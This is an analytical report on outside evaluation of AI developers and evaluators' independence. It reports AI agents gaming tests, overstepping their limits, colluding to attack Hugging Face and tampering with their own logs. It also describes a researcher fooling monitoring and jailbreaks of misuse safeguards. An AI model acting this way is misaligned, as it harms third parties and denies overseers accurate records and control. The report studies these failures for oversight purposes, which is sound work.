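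Even after a model crosses the threshold for automated research, this version requires a full review only if the public report is "significantly redacted". Anthropic defines this as redactions that leave readers unable to judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report meets this definition.

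Read literally, this definition covers material that Anthropic removes from a report but not evidence that it never includes. The survey illustrates this gap. Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on any redactions in the February report, because the survey's questions were never in it. METR found the problems only after Anthropic sent it the questions separately. A company could avoid a compulsory review by writing a short report with no redactions.

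The Trust's later power to request a review could fill the gap, if the Trust uses it. Mowshowitz, writing as Zvi (2026), noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust hadn't requested one for the August report, and said he would have requested one for the next report at the latest. According to Zinner, METR saw the unredacted August report anyway, so Anthropic sometimes goes further than the clause requires. The compulsory rule may soon matter more, since Anthropic said in November that it had met the threshold for automated research.

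### Four companies at once

Reviews of this kind begin with an argument the developer has chosen to make. In early 2026, METR instead tried to assess the risk independently at several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the exercise, which METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

METR asked whether AI agents inside four AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on its own without human knowledge or permission. Between 16 February and 16 March, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning. Each also provided private information about how it used and monitored AI and how fast its models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which non-public facts could be published, and then wrote a public report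 on all four.

METR organised its evidence as a detective might, under means, motive and opportunity.

METR judged the agents' means using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information about how the companies used their agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that it was easy to check whether the work was right. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.

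To assess motive, METR looked at real incidents, some of which the companies had reported to it privately, and at cheating in its own tests. It put little weight on staged demonstrations of misbehaviour or on standard tests of a model's tendencies. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

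For the evidence on opportunity, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and managed to disable or fool the company's monitoring with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because they need to write out their reasoning to do anything that difficult. This conclusion depends on companies not teaching their models to hide that reasoning, and Anthropic had to correct its answer on that subject in 2025.

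METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but couldn't have kept a large one hidden from a company actively looking for it, or kept one running if the company prioritized shutting it down. It expected these limits to weaken substantially within months.

No company could veto the joint report, so METR had more independence than when it reviewed Anthropic. But each company could withhold or anonymise its private information, and METR mentioned this only where it thought the omission mattered a great deal to its conclusions. It acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were left out as a result. A company could also leave before approving its material, without any announcement, so readers can't tell whether the four companies in the report are the only ones that began the exercise.

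These conditions limit what anyone can infer about individual companies, particularly as METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. They weaken the overall finding less. Even the evidence the companies approved was enough to establish that a small rogue deployment was plausible, and if they mostly removed unflattering details, the real situation was probably worse than METR could show.

A whole-company assessment also doesn't have to coincide with a product launch. METR considers this approach much better suited to assessing the danger of models misbehaving inside the company, where engineers may use a model for months before customers see it. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

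### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

In July, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems over several days. This was a much larger example of overstepping than anything METR had staged. OpenAI then let two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, examine the records on its premises. The three published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

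The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they tried to conceal what they did. OpenAI added the last question, about whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was fair, although the answer could also make the models look less to blame. The investigators were not to judge OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. They also left out how training had produced the behaviour and what the agents did to OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

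OpenAI first invited the team for two days and provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out that this left gaps. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and by the end they had about 1,300 transcripts with unedited reasoning, as well as more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke with nine researchers in some depth.

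The extra visits changed the findings. On the third one, for example, the team learned that a word it had taken for a project phase was the name of an agent that organised much of the work. The team then checked whether the records were complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. The transcripts covered well over 95 per cent of the relevant message activity, though many were missing small parts.

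According to the investigators, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to get a passing mark. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated marking worked, not to steal the answers. Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway, so those agents didn't join simply because they misunderstood their instructions.

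The investigators also checked whether agents had tampered with their own records, and found successful tampering in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the examples they saw were small experiments and easy to spot. The finding is still worrying for future auditors, because transcripts are among the best evidence of what an agent did and why.

OpenAI published its own account on the same day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, covers both and points out that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything. The two accounts aren't fully independent, because OpenAI drew partly on the outside team's work. The outside report also doesn't confirm OpenAI's, because METR didn't see OpenAI's report in advance and had no mandate to check it. The outside team added its own reading of the raw records, with an estimate of how much was missing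 and examples of the agents' reasoning that readers can judge for themselves. OpenAI limited those examples to 30 direct quotations, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and the team paraphrased some of the rest.

Nobody could read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so the team gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model made by the company under investigation and one of the models whose agents had exchanged the messages. Relying on AI in this way is a weakness that will probably become common. The investigators checked what they could, but they missed some mistakes for a while and expect that others remain. This gives more reason to doubt the finer details than the main findings, which the team could compare directly with messages and transcripts.

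According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR also says that investigators conducting a deeper inquiry should be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. In August, the investigators had interviews and transcripts, but they couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated, and the training was out of scope. So the public has a fairly good account of what the agents did and how they justified it, but no independent explanation of why OpenAI's training produced agents that would do it.

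### What government institutes add

The American and British institutes mostly test models and safeguards instead of reviewing arguments. They have national security expertise that private evaluators may lack, and they can test for dangers that involve classified information.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two previously unknown security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT agent in July 2025. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer the agent was working on and impersonate its user on other websites. CAISI at first thought the flaws were harmless, but its specialists in AI and in conventional security then worked together to develop an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

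The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI gave it versions of the models with some safeguards removed, unreleased prototypes of its filters, and access to the reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI also switched off the system that would normally have banned the testers' accounts. The two teams met about once a week, and the institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. After each round, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the institute attacked them again. By the end, the institute could still find universal jailbreaks, but they required sophisticated techniques and set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker.

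This is OpenAI's account of a successful collaboration, and companies have little reason to write about unsuccessful ones. The examples are still specific enough to be convincing, but they come from an area where tester and developer want much the same thing. No company wants its product to let strangers take over its customers' computers, and a fix that takes a day delays nothing. Their interests would conflict much more sharply if a tester found that a model had crossed a capability threshold.

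In September 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack harms its targets by tampering with something they depend on, such as software they install. Simulations can't show how often customers would see such an attack, but the comparison suggests that the newer model was more prone to this kind of unsanctioned action.

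Evaluators can also have accidents with models like these. UK AISI has published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during one of its routine cyber tests. On 1 October, it described the security changes it had since made to its testing and the work that remained.

UK AISI says it works with developers to inform governments about the risks and to help companies strengthen their systems. Neither purpose involves approving a model for release.

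### Too little time, and no brake

Outside testers usually see only a small sample of what a model will do. If an agent does something seriously harmful once in every 10,000 tasks, an evaluator with time for 2,000 tasks has about an 18 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If customers give the agent a million tasks a day, the harmful behaviour will occur about 100 times a day. More time would help, as it did at OpenAI in August, but no realistic amount of testing will match the variety of real use.

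The sample also differs in kind from real use. The British institute's simulations, Anthropic's alignment tests and METR's coding tasks are all designed situations, which a model may recognise as tests. For this reason, METR was sensible to rely more on real incidents when it assessed the four companies. But evaluators learn about many incidents only if a company detects and chooses to report them, so a developer with poor monitoring may look safer than one that watches its models closely.

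At least one event has supported METR's broad judgement. In May, METR reported that agents facing hard tasks routinely overstepped their limits to get a result. Two months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company because they couldn't pass a test. But METR hadn't predicted that attack, and its general finding gave OpenAI no particular reason to expect it that week.

None of these evaluators could have stopped a release. Under Anthropic's April policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive any outside comments on a risk report that are available when they make their decision, but they don't have to wait for a review. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the outside review before the board and the Trust consider a report. METR published its May review months after Claude Opus 4.6 became publicly available. Even if METR had concluded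 that the risk was high, the policy would not have required Anthropic to withdraw the model. METR could have applied pressure only by publishing its review, and Anthropic had kept the right to veto that.

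## Who selects and pays the evaluator, and who controls publication

Anthropic didn't use its veto over METR's 2025 review, but an evaluator who wants to be invited back may soften a report without being asked. An outside review therefore removes the developer's conflict of interest only if the reviewer doesn't depend on the developer.

### How the conflict reaches an outsider

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can bias the result even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose Calder 3 is exactly at a threshold, and three evaluators are each equally likely to measure it slightly too low or slightly too high, independently of one another. An evaluator picked at random would put the model below the threshold half the time. If Calder can tell from earlier work whose methods will give the lowest score and hires that evaluator, the model will score below the threshold 88 per cent of the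 time (1 − 0.5³).

Payment adds to this mainly because evaluators hope for more work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers all its outside assessors money or free use of its models, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. That rules out the most direct pressure, but an evaluator that depends on such fees still has to think about the next contract. Developers do return to the same evaluators. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI's system card in July 2026, four months before OpenAI signed a larger agreement with Apollo. OpenAI may have returned only because of Apollo's skill, since few organisations specialise in testing models for deception.

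The prospect of being bought by the developer can raise the stakes for an evaluator much further. Goodfire, another of OpenAI's new assessors, makes tools for studying what happens inside a model. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Mowshowitz (thezvi), cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which is some evidence that it values its independence. But a company that might receive another offer has a reason to stay on good terms with the bidder.

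Evaluators' staff may also want jobs at the companies they test. Tomek Korbak worked at UK AISI and Mikita Balesni at Apollo when they led *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper on monitoring models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Both later joined OpenAI. Such moves also have benefits, because former evaluators know what outsiders need to see.

An evaluator that refuses money still depends on developers for access. METR and Redwood Research told Reuters that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. This worry shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the Hugging Face report, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They stood by the findings and said that OpenAI's feedback had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Their admission is still good evidence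 that access can influence a report, because the evaluators were not paid.

METR also has an intellectual tie to the companies. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions that it has continued to help AI companies develop their safety policies. It may therefore find it harder to criticise the basic design of a policy than how a company applied it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on the effects of changing these incentives comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many polluting plants there had to have an auditor measure their emissions each year and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

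Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants and randomly moved 233 of them to the new system, while the other 240 went on as before. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee, which was high enough to cover a proper audit.
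- Engineers from independent technical colleges went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust from their chimneys. The repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, as would be expected if auditors had invented them to show compliance. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met a standard.

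The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system. If emissions followed a bell curve, this would move a typical plant from the 50th percentile of pollution to about the 42nd. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which were most at risk of action by the regulator.

Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the new system didn't work only by attracting more honest people. But the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements or the fixed fee.

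Evidence of the same problem in finance is less clear. Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, roughly half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that hid large debts. Bond issuers usually pay for their own credit ratings, and before the 2008 crisis they could approach several agencies and hire the most generous. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Poor models and falling house prices explain part of the downgrades, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the conflict of interest.

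### What carries over to AI

AI developers mostly choose who examines them, as the plants did, and can choose someone else next time. The plants had to hire someone, but a developer that dislikes strict evaluators can often go without an evaluator or invite one to study a narrower question. Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum leaves this decision to developers, who "may engage" outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to give meaningful results.

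The repeat measurements are harder to copy in AI evaluation. An engineer can take a second reading from the same chimney, and a large gap between the two readings suggests that somebody lied. But METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied greatly depending on how it scored the same set of runs, so two honest AI evaluators could disagree widely. If the developer kept the exact model and the records, a second team could still check whether the first had run the tests it described and read the transcripts correctly.

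AI evaluators may also be biased in a different way from Gujarat's auditors. Those auditors seem to have known in many cases that their numbers were false, and people can stop lying when they no longer gain from it. The advisers in the experiments by Moore and colleagues sincerely misjudged a company's value, and changing how they were paid made no significant difference. If AI evaluators' errors are mostly sincere, a central fund will help less than it did in Gujarat, but it would still stop developers from choosing evaluators whose errors favor them.

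The plants cut their pollution because a regulator could punish them, whereas an AI developer can read an accurate report and release the model anyway. The experiment therefore supports independent assignment as a way to get more accurate reports, but as a way to get safer models only if someone can act on those reports.

### What METR takes and refuses

METR has tried to stay independent of AI companies by restricting who can fund it. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and that it can't take donations from employees of frontier developers or donations made at their direction. It does accept large amounts of free tokens, the units companies use to measure use of their models. METR's *Featured Research* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided tokens and access. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office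 on the risk of losing control of AI.

Most of the rest comes from donors. In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. An evaluator with that much money can afford to lose the free tokens, but it still can't buy access to a model that a developer hasn't released.

Donors can have conflicts of interest too. METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes the wealth of Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. This ties METR to Anthropic much less closely than owning shares would. Philanthropists who worry about AI catastrophe might also prefer an evaluator that finds danger, so replacing company money with donations could bias evaluators toward overstating risk instead of understating it. METR's record shows little sign of this, since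 it has repeatedly agreed with developers that the risk from a particular model was low.

Other evaluators take company money and disclose it, but disclosure is much less useful if the client can decide when it happens. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists paid engagements with OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though it may omit those under $30,000. In one of them, OpenAI paid Epoch to develop FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that OpenAI then used to advertise its models. Epoch acknowledged in January 2025 that its contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of OpenAI's o3 model, so some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known OpenAI was involved.

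### Who can stop a report

A developer that can't influence a finding may still be able to keep it private. The contract extracts that OpenAI published in 2025 required outside testers to get written approval before publishing research based on their work. They also treated anything a tester created or discovered with an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information, which would include a dangerous ability found before launch. The contract's terms were confidential too, so a tester might have been unable to tell readers what it had agreed to. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the extracts, because they let readers see how much control the contract gave it.

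A comparison by the Future of Life Institute shows that practice varied widely among companies in 2025. Evaluators who independently tested OpenAI's released models could publish freely, but this didn't cover the versions with fewer safeguards, which reveal the most about dangerous abilities. OpenAI also had the final say over what its system cards included about outside tests. Google DeepMind paid outside testers whom it didn't name, and its own staff rated the severity of the testers' findings and wrote the reports.

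Approval rights don't always lead to censorship. Lucas Sato, of METR, listed what its 2025 report on GPT-5 left out: details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said none of it affected the conclusions. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, which still described the model's extensive cheating. These examples are reassuring about the published reports, but they don't show whether a more damaging report went unpublished, or whether the evaluators left something out because they knew who would read the draft.

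In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give up much of their control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside them might take trade secrets to rivals.

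Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. Reuters' sources were anonymous, but the companies' replies confirm part of the story, since Anthropic acknowledged keeping the right to approve some evaluators' reports.

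The companies' worry about secrets is reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. But the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. A new training method, for example, might be worth billions to a rival and also teach models to hide their reasoning.

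### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was developing three tiers of access for evaluators, Reuters reported. Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still redact material, but the evaluators can publicly challenge the redactions. The third tier has similar publication rights and adds access close to an employee's.

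METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space at the company, and roughly the same access as its risk assessment teams. They can publish on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions only in narrow categories. These include customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

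This is a large improvement on the terms of the 2025 review. METR can now look for evidence that Anthropic didn't think to include. It may also publish more freely because it can dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted information, which would embarrass Anthropic if its reason for the redaction were weak.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners in the largest banks. The comparison describes METR's access better than its authority. Anthropic invited METR, whereas a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away. METR can only publish, while regulators can order a bank to change what it does.

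The lower tiers leave more room for influence. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing at the first tier the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review. A trial makes sense when the material is dangerous, but it leaves Anthropic to decide whether SecureBio gets these. A reviewer who hopes for them may hesitate to criticise the company.

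Faculty, which Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group to help companies adopt Claude. This resembles Andersen's position at Enron, which it audited while also earning money from it in other ways. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical. His statement doesn't remove Accenture's interest in Claude's success, but Faculty could publish how it separates its evaluations from the joint business.

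### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Each covers a different question:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; agreed models, periods and questions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | One training run; a broader test of monitoring awaits agreement |
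| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks; no publication of results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Some of the access given to evaluators is unusual. Apollo, for instance, can see relevant training code and data and can query intermediate versions of a model. John Steidley of Palisade Research, another safety group, says this matters because if a model scores well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, only the training data can show whether the company trained it to pass that test (TecnoAndroid, *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*).

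Apollo's terms are the best documented, and they can be set beside those that METR proposed for the industry in October:

| METR's proposal | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ideally, access to code and systems like that of an employee studying the same question | Close to that of the risk assessment teams | Information relevant to the agreed questions |
| Private interviews with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff selected by OpenAI; Apollo may suggest names |
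| Timely publication | No veto over findings | Two reports with independent conclusions |
| Openness about redactions and limits on access | METR can dispute redactions publicly | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It agreed not to withhold anything merely because it was unflattering, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. That promise is hard to enforce, because nearly everything about an unreleased model is intellectual property, and Apollo can't judge a refusal without seeing what OpenAI withheld.

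Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that it declined. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but an employee's account is most valuable when it contradicts the company's. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) adds that Apollo must send follow-up questions about confidential information through OpenAI.

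Critics compared the agreements with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge on 12 September to match Anthropic in giving embedded evaluators employee-level access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual team members, and points to a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the footnote supports the article's point. Mowshowitz, who welcomed the agreements as a first step, notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policy.

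OpenAI's announcement refers to the White House Accord instead of Altman's pledge. The agreements may well satisfy the accord, which doesn't say how reviews should work, but they don't yet satisfy the pledge. OpenAI called this a first phase. Transluce's planned follow-up in early 2027 would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model, which is much closer to the conflict of interest.

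### Three dismissals

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In early October, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Balesni, Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni says he helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation.

In an account quoted by The Indian Express (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies.

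Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had been given access for earlier work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it. The three wrote to the board's Safety and Security Committee that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI says an investigation found that all three fired employees had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that there was a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described. It denies firing anyone for raising concerns. In *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report published by KJZZ, OpenAI adds that each had violated policies more than once and that the problems went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company also says it agrees with the letter's recommendations.

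The two accounts may overlap. OpenAI could have dismissed Korbak for what he told METR, as he says, and he could also have broken a rule by telling it. Whether the dismissal was fair depends on what he shared and what OpenAI had authorised him to share, and neither side has published that. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to keep personnel records private, but its silence leaves employees unsure what they may tell evaluators. They could reasonably decide to say as little as possible, even if all three dismissals were justified.

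Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR, but the relationship continued. On 22 October, METR and Redwood published the results of a three-week attempt to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring. The attempt had uncovered several new weaknesses. OpenAI signed its new agreement with METR the following month. The three researchers nevertheless saw the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge, and argued that the terms made it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted. A rule that lets OpenAI choose which employees an evaluator may meet is especially awkward so soon after OpenAI fired an evaluator's main contact.

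### Loosening the developer's hold

The reform that follows most directly from the Gujarat evidence is to have someone other than the developer choose the evaluator. A regulator could keep a list of qualified evaluators and assign one to each developer at random. The developer could object to an evaluator over a conflict of interest or a security problem, but couldn't pick the replacement. This would stop developers from choosing evaluators for their lenient methods. Random assignment works less well when the list is short. If only three organisations can test a model for deception, each developer will get the same one about every third time, and the evaluator will know that it will assess that developer again.

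With pooled funding, developers would not pay their own evaluators directly. They could instead pay a levy into a shared fund in proportion to their spending on training, and the fund would pay evaluators at fixed rates. In the United States, a levy on listed companies already pays for the board that oversees auditors, although each company still pays its own auditor. A levy on developers would also reduce the pressure on evaluators to please donors. The body that runs the fund would have power over evaluators, so its members would also need to be independent of developers.

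Cooling-off periods address conflicts of interest created by future jobs. After Enron, the United States barred a company from hiring someone into a top finance post within a year of their working on its audit. A similar rule could stop an embedded evaluator from joining the developer for a year after the assessment. But the field is small, and researchers might avoid becoming evaluators if the rule kept them from their best-paid alternative. Paying evaluators during the waiting period would help.

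The developers have discussed another restriction, which would prevent evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but worsen the conflict of interest, because an evaluator with a single client has more to lose by offending it than an evaluator with several. The developers have also discussed having employees observe the embedded teams at work, which would be hard to combine with the private interviews METR wants.

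Disclosure is the easiest remedy to adopt, and probably the weakest on its own. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who could see it better. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid to push the estimate up suggested about $20, or about $24 when they had to disclose that incentive. Disclosure may have made them feel freer to exaggerate, or they may have expected listeners to discount their advice. Readers of an AI evaluation still need to know who paid for it and who approved it, but they shouldn't assume that disclosure removes the bias.

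AEF-1, to which METR's staff contributed, is a standard for the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. A common standard lets an evaluator refuse poor terms without seeming difficult, and lets readers ask why a report doesn't meet it. But a developer can decline to adopt it. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that norms for embedded assessments "have yet to be standardized", about a year after METR reported its work on AEF-1. More than 200 researchers have signed a separate letter setting out minimum conditions: independent control over findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. If the leading evaluators all refused to work on weaker terms, developers that had promised outside assessments would have to negotiate.

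Better technology could remove some of the reasons for secrecy. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test in which AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, examined Google's Gemini without seeing the model's weights or showing Google its questions. After both parties approved the code, the encrypted questions and weights went into a protected computing environment. But AVERI gave its report to Google in confidence, and nobody published a safety score. The method can protect a developer's secrets, but somebody still has to decide whether to publish the results.

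### Too few evaluators

Most of these remedies assume there are enough evaluators to choose from. In the roughly six weeks after 22 September, METR published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report and the test of OpenAI's monitoring, and its president gave written evidence to the US Senate. It also embedded six people at Anthropic and agreed to work inside OpenAI. If all twelve developers that METR counted as having safety policies wanted a team of six, they would need 72 embedded evaluators, who would mostly cover one family of risks.

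The sector has grown quickly. When *Clarifying METR's auditing role* appeared, METR had tried only informal testing procedures and had no formal access arrangements. But funding remains uneven. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, describes grants of $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research, made partly because the EU AI Office lacks the capacity to enforce its own safety standards without help from nonprofits. To buy Goodfire, OpenAI reportedly considered paying about 70 times what METR raised in its best-publicised six months.

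More money would let evaluators hire, but experienced people are scarce, and developers want to hire them too. If a regulator began assigning evaluators at random now, it would often have to choose between an organisation that already works closely with the developer and one that has never tested a frontier model. Using the newcomers for repeat checks of other evaluators' work would give them experience before they led an assessment. Such checks are also the part of the Gujarat system that AI evaluation most obviously lacks.

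## Compliance audits and the laws that require them

A compliance audit checks whether a company follows its own safety policy, not whether the policy is strict enough. None of the four assessors that OpenAI appointed in November checks the company's compliance with its policy. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, have promised to commission compliance audits, and Illinois has passed a law that requires them.

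### How an audit would run

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) work through the choices a company would face, starting with whom to hire. They rate six kinds of firm on five criteria, and none does well on all five. The Big Four accounting firms know how to run a compliance audit and keep secrets, but know little about frontier AI. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know frontier AI, but in May 2025 they had never done a compliance audit. Law firms are good at interviewing staff, and legal privilege can protect their findings, though it would also make them easier to keep from the public. Homewood and colleagues favour pairing an accounting firm with an evaluator or other experts.

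The auditor then needs evidence, which comes in four kinds. Suppose Calder's policy says that a committee must approve a safety report before each release. Structural evidence, such as an organisation chart, shows that the committee exists. Procedural evidence, such as its minutes, shows that it met and voted. Operational evidence comes from talking to people. For example, a committee member might say she received the 90-page report an hour before the vote. Technical evidence, such as the file server's log, might show that only two of the seven members opened it.

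The auditor can grade what she finds by judging it directly against the policy, or she can turn the policy into a list of controls and check whether each is in place. For example, "promptly apply appropriate safeguards" might become "the biology filter covers all customer traffic on the day of release". She can also score each process for maturity. This shows whether the company is improving, but a process could score well even if staff skipped it for an important release.

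A list of controls makes the audit more consistent, but whoever writes the list is interpreting the policy. If Calder writes it, the auditor will be checking compliance with Calder's interpretation. The list is still useful if it is written early enough. If an auditor had turned OpenAI's 2025 framework into controls when it was published, someone would have had to decide then whether the misalignment safeguards were required only for models with long-range autonomy. That was ten months before OpenAI had a model that gave it a stake in the answer.

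Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three packages:

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an evaluator | Big Four firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus interviews | All four kinds |
| Grading | Against the policy as written | Short list of controls | Full list of controls |
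| Public learns | That an audit took place | Overall result | Summary report |
| If the company falls short | Nothing waits | Some actions wait until a few key areas comply | Some actions wait until key areas comply |
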